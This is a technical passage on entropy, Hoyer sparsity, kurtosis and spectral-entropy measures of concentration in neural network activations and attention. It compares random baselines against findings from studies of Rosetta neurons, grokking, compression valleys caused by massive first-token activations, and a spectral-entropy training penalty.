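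| Gaussian after ReLU | 0.977 | 0.38n | 0.32n |
| Gaussian after ReLU, squares | 1.423 | 0.24n | 0.17n |
| Softmax, s = 1 | 0.5 | 0.61n | 0.37n |

Physicists use the values for squares as a baseline when studying how widely a quantum state spreads over its possible configurations. *Realistic many-body quantum systems vs full random matrices* (2016) derives log(0.48n) for the entropy and about n/3 for the participation ratio. *Investigating finite-size effects in random matrices by counting resonances* (2024) gives an exact formula for the average entropy. With this formula, the gap from log n is 0.633 nats for ten entries, 0.720 for a hundred and 0.729 for a thousand, so 0.730 is accurate for any realistic layer. *Nonequilibrium quantum states emerging from flippable spins in random networks* (2025) gives the average sum of squared shares as exactly 3/(n + 2).

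(That paper calls the sum of squared shares the "inverse participation ratio", while *Fuzzy Erdos-Renyi random graphs* (2026) uses the same name for its reciprocal, about n/3.)

The softmax formula is less robust because a few high scores can dominate the sum. It works only when n is much larger than e^(s²), which is 2.7 for s = 1 but about 8,100 for s = 3. With 1,000 positions, it is accurate at s = 1, somewhat too low at s = 2 and unreliable at s = 3.

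### How a baseline changes the reading

In a layer of 8,192 neurons, Gaussian noise gives squared activations with an entropy of about 8.28 nats, or an effective number of about 3,950 neurons. A trained layer with the same effective number therefore does not by itself show that fewer than half of its neurons carry the activity. An effective number of 800 would be about 10% of the value for uniform activity and 20% of the value expected from noise.

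The baseline also affects comparisons between layers of different widths. The squares of random activations have an entropy of about log n − 0.73, so dividing by log n gives 0.84 for a layer of 100 neurons and 0.92 for a layer of 10,000. An analyst could mistake that gap for a real difference in concentration. Subtracting the entropy from log n − 0.73 avoids the problem, although the result can be negative because a layer's activations can be more evenly spread than random ones.

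When entropy is computed from squared activations, the Gaussian baseline is also the average score an activation vector would get in randomly rotated axes. This is because randomly rotating the axes makes the vector's entries behave like Gaussian noise with a fixed sum of squares. An entropy clearly below the baseline means that the activity lines up with individual neurons better than with arbitrary directions.

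That alignment does not necessarily come from training. In the table, random activations after ReLU already score 0.69 nats below the random-axes value because half of them are zero. Real neurons also differ in average activation and depend on one another, so an untrained copy of the network, measured on the same inputs, is probably a better control than any formula, as it was for the routers of expert models.

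The useful baseline for an attention row's entropy is log n − s²/2, where s is the standard deviation of the row's scores. Entropy far below this baseline means that a few scores stand out more than they would in a normal distribution. Entropy close to it suggests that the scores are merely large, with no position singled out.

### Participation ratio, Hoyer sparsity and kurtosis

Other measures of sparsity also have values that noise would produce. Hoyer sparsity is

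(√n − Σ|xᵢ| / √(Σxᵢ²)) / (√n − 1)

Hoyer's sparsity measure is 0 when all entries have the same magnitude and 1 when only one is nonzero. For 1,000 random Gaussian activations, it is about 0.21 before ReLU and about 0.45 after. A score of 0.45 in a ReLU layer is therefore not evidence of learned sparsity.

Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the squared variance. When the mean is zero, it equals n Σxᵢ⁴/(Σxᵢ²)², which is n divided by the participation ratio of the squares. A Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3, which is why its participation ratio is n/3. Researchers usually subtract 3 to get the excess kurtosis, which, unlike the other measures, is zero for Gaussian noise. Activations split equally between +1 and −1, the most even case, have an excess kurtosis of −2.

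Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, used this zero point to compare "Rosetta neurons", whose activations closely match those of a neuron in an independently trained model on the same inputs, with other neurons. In language models, they compared each neuron's output weights with the vector of every token in the vocabulary and computed the excess kurtosis of the similarities. In the Pythia family, the average rose with model size for Rosetta neurons and stayed near zero for the others. Excess kurtosis is more informative here than entropy relative to uniform, because it shows that the second group looks like noise, when entropy would have made it look mildly concentrated.

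The number of Rosetta neurons also grew with model size, but only as roughly the 0.5 to 0.7 power of the total number of neurons, so they are a smaller and more selective minority in larger models. Dravid and colleagues rightly treat kurtosis as indirect evidence that a neuron stands for one concept. Their kurtosis measure describes output weights rather than activations, and because the fourth power removes signs, a neuron that strongly suppresses a few tokens can score as high as one that promotes them.

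One example does connect selectivity with behaviour. A Rosetta neuron picked out JavaScript functions from a collection in several programming languages with an F1 score of 0.98 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.09 for another neuron that also fired on JavaScript. The difference is large, but the result covers only one neuron, chosen because it responded to JavaScript.

### Hurley and Rickard's criteria

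Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, set out six properties that a measure of sparsity should have. Most have names from the economics of inequality, with the size of each entry treated as wealth.

- Robin Hood: moving wealth from a richer entry to a poorer one, the evening-out step behind majorisation, lowers the score.
- Scaling: multiplying every entry by the same positive number changes nothing.
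- Rising Tide: adding the same amount to every entry lowers the score, unless all were equal.
- Cloning: joining the vector to an exact copy of itself changes nothing.
- Bill Gates: once one entry is rich enough, making it richer raises the score.
- Babies: adding an entry of zero raises the score.

Of the 15 measures tested, only the Gini coefficient met all six criteria, and Hoyer sparsity failed only Cloning. The last three rows of this table follow from the definitions.

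| Measure | Robin Hood | Scaling | Rising Tide | Cloning | Bill Gates | Babies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Hoyer sparsity | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 1 / participation ratio, squares | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| KL from uniform, absolute values | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| KL from uniform, squares | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
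| 1 − normalised entropy, absolute values | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |

(Hoyer sparsity and one minus the normalised entropy cannot rise any further once a single entry holds everything, so they pass Babies only outside that case.)

KL from uniform satisfies Cloning because appending a copy of the vector adds log 2 to both log n and the entropy, leaving their difference unchanged. It satisfies Rising Tide because adding a constant to every entry mixes the shares with the uniform distribution, which lowers the divergence. Robin Hood and Scaling hold directly, and Hurley and Rickard prove that any measure satisfying Robin Hood, Scaling and Cloning must also satisfy Bill Gates and Babies.

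Their table lists Shannon entropy as failing all six criteria, but they tested entropy itself, which rises as a vector becomes more even, so the result does not count against KL from uniform. They also mark entropy as failing Scaling, although their formula normalises the entries and so cannot depend on their scale. *Toward Unifying Group Fairness Evaluation from a Sparsity Perspective* (2025) lists the PQ Index as meeting all six criteria, so the Gini coefficient is no longer the only published measure listed as doing so.

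Entropy computed from squared activations can violate the Robin Hood property, which says that moving some size from a larger entry to a smaller one should make a vector count as less concentrated. Changing (10, 4, 0) to (10, 3, 1) is such a move, and it raises the entropy of the absolute values from 0.598 to 0.759. But the entropy of the squares falls from 0.401 to 0.334, because the total of the squares drops from 116 to 110 and the largest entry's share of it grows. Squared activations measure energy, which can become more concentrated while the activations' sizes become more even.

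A measure can fail a criterion without being defective. The participation ratio, for example, fails Cloning and Babies because, like the effective number, it reflects how many neurons are in use rather than what fraction. None of the six criteria concerns chance, so even a measure that meets them all needs a random baseline.

### Several measures on the same networks

*Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (Leon, 2026) reports Hoyer sparsity, effective rank and an entropy score for the same small networks. The study is about grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but does well on new data only much later. Each network had 1,000 ReLU neurons and some combination of seven mechanisms modelled on the brain, such as homeostasis, which adjusts each neuron's threshold to keep its firing rate near a target.

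In one task, the answer depended on three of 40 inputs. The 15 combinations that generalised fastest had an average Hoyer sparsity of 0.996 per input, and the 15 slowest had 0.801. Their normalised effective ranks were 0.009 and 0.089 respectively, or roughly 9 and 89 directions out of 1,000. By both measures, the fastest combinations had more concentrated activity.

Dead neurons make some of the other scores misleading. In the fastest combination, 83.3% of neurons never fired, and the average neuron was inactive on 86.3% of inputs. The neurons that did fire must have been inactive on only about 18% of inputs. Yet the Hoyer sparsity of a neuron's activity across inputs averaged 0.855, which under Leon's definition would mean that typical neurons respond to few inputs. Leon assigns an all-zero vector a score of 1. If that rule applies here, the live neurons averaged only about 0.13.

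The entropy score, called specialisation, is one minus the normalised entropy of a neuron's activity over classes. It averaged 0.024 in the same networks, apparently with dead neurons counted as zero. A related score, the share of a neuron's activity that falls in the class that activates it most, averaged 0.096, although with two classes a live neuron scores at least 0.5. Dead neurons thus raise one measure of selectivity and lower another, but it would be easy to report both for live neurons only.

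The measures disagreed on the second task, which involved four noisy clusters of points. The first two rows below use the same six mechanisms.

| Network | Perfect on new data | Hoyer sparsity per input | Normalised effective rank | Specialisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six mechanisms, all connections | yes | 0.829 | 0.191 | 0.726 |
| Six mechanisms, 35% of connections | yes | 0.847 | 0.466 | 0.429 |
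| One mechanism (decorrelation) | never | 0.364 | 0.467 | 0.083 |

Removing connections left Hoyer sparsity almost unchanged but more than doubled the effective rank, to nearly that of the network that failed. Leon concludes that successful generalisation has no single signature in this task. The failed network's Hoyer sparsity is below 0.45, the value for random ReLU activations, because most of its neurons fired on most inputs.

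### Directions instead of neurons

Effective rank does not depend on the coordinate axes, so it can give the opposite result from the neuron-level measures. Suppose four tokens have the vectors (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). Each vector has zero entropy over neurons, but the four singular values are equal, so the spectral entropy (the entropy of the singular values) has its maximum value, log 4. If all four vectors were (1, 1, 1, 1), each would have the maximum entropy over neurons and the spectral entropy would be zero.

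Some papers normalise the singular values, and others normalise their squares, which are the eigenvalues of the matrix of dot products between tokens. As with activations, squaring makes the distribution look more concentrated. Under the usual definition of effective rank, which uses unsquared singular values, the effective rank is never lower than the exponential of the entropy of the normalised squares. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025), which uses squares, states that it is never higher.

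When spectral entropy is computed from squared singular values, random vectors usually score close to the uniform maximum. For a prompt of T tokens with random Gaussian vectors of length d, the entropy is about log T − T/(2d) when T is at most d, compared with log T for a uniform spectrum. With 400 tokens and 2,048 channels, the gap is only 0.1 nats, so chance does not explain large drops in spectral entropy.

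Skean and colleagues found such drops in the middle layers of Pythia models, which predict the next token. Entropy stayed high throughout BERT, which uses the text on both sides of each token. An image model trained to predict the next patch also had a drop, while four other image models did not, so Skean and colleagues attribute the drop to training on next-step prediction. *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) reports a similar high–low–high pattern in Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B.

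Middle layers also gave better vectors than the last layer for tasks such as sorting and grouping texts. Some middle layer nearly always did better across the 32 tasks tested, with average gains between 2% and 16%. Skean and colleagues suggest that the middle layers discard noise and keep useful information.

### One very large token

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, offer a more mechanical explanation for the drop. Massive activations usually appear on the first token and make its vector far longer than the others. Let M be its squared length, R the sum of the other tokens' squared lengths, and α a number between 0 and 1 for how closely the others line up with it. They prove that the largest singular value σ₁ satisfies

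σ₁² ≥ M + αR

The largest direction therefore holds at least a share p = (M + αR)/(M + R) of the total, and by the grouping rule the entropy is at most

−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) + (1 − p) log(r − 1)

where r is the number of nonzero singular values. For 100 tokens, with 99 of equal length and α = 0, this gives the following limits.

| First token's length relative to the others | Highest possible entropy (nats) |
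|---|---|
| 1 | 4.61 |
| 10 | 2.98 |
| 100 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.0015 |

In six models, entropy fell and attention sinks appeared in the layers where the first token's vector suddenly grew much longer. The correlation between changes in length and entropy was −0.9. In LLaMA3 8B, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the first feed-forward block's contribution to the first token, whose vector was then at most twice as long as the others. Entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of dropping to 0.02, and the attention sinks disappeared. The paper labels these entropy values both as bits and as normalised entropy. Together with the theorem, this result is strong evidence that one long vector causes the drop in entropy.

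Low spectral entropy is weaker evidence that the model compresses its information. In the table's example, the other 99 vectors could all be perpendicular to one another. Their spectral entropy would then be log 99 = 4.60 nats, even though the entropy of all 100 vectors is 0.0015 nats. Computing the entropy again without the first token, as some studies do for attention rows, would show how much compression remains. Without that check, good performance on text tasks in the middle layers may only coincide with low entropy.

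The link between massive activations and sinks is also weaker than the experiment suggests. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) finds that arranging normalisation differently can suppress massive activations while the sinks remain. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) likewise reports that massive activations emerge abruptly in one layer and reduce the diversity of the vectors after that layer.

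### Training towards even singular values

If concentration in a few directions is harmful, training could penalise it. Pan and Woodard (2026), in *GeoLAN*, add a penalty for each attention head:

(log d − H)²

Here H is the entropy of the normalised singular values of the head's attention matrix, and d is the dimension of the head's query and key vectors. A second penalty pushes token vectors to spread evenly across all directions.

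They describe the first penalty as favouring equal singular values, but for long texts its target is lower than the spectral entropy that equal singular values would give. Llama-3-8B has d = 128, so the penalty is zero at 4.85 nats and grows again above that, although the attention matrix of a 2,048-token text can reach 7.62 nats. High spectral entropy also does not mean broad attention, since the near-identity maps of benign collapse have almost equal singular values but almost zero entropy in every row.

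Pan and Woodard fine-tuned four models with both penalties and compared them with ordinary weight decay, using four random seeds. In Llama-3-8B, token vectors became less crowded around a few directions, by 1.33 standard deviations on one measure, and simple classifiers needed fewer directions to recover concepts. In Gemma-3-1B, the crowding increased by 1.35 standard deviations. Pan and Woodard suggest that small models need to pack several concepts into the same directions. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, matched or exceeded the control's in three of the four models; in Gemma-3-4B it was 0.60 against 0.59. Because these comparisons used both penalties together, they do not isolate the effect of the entropy penalty.
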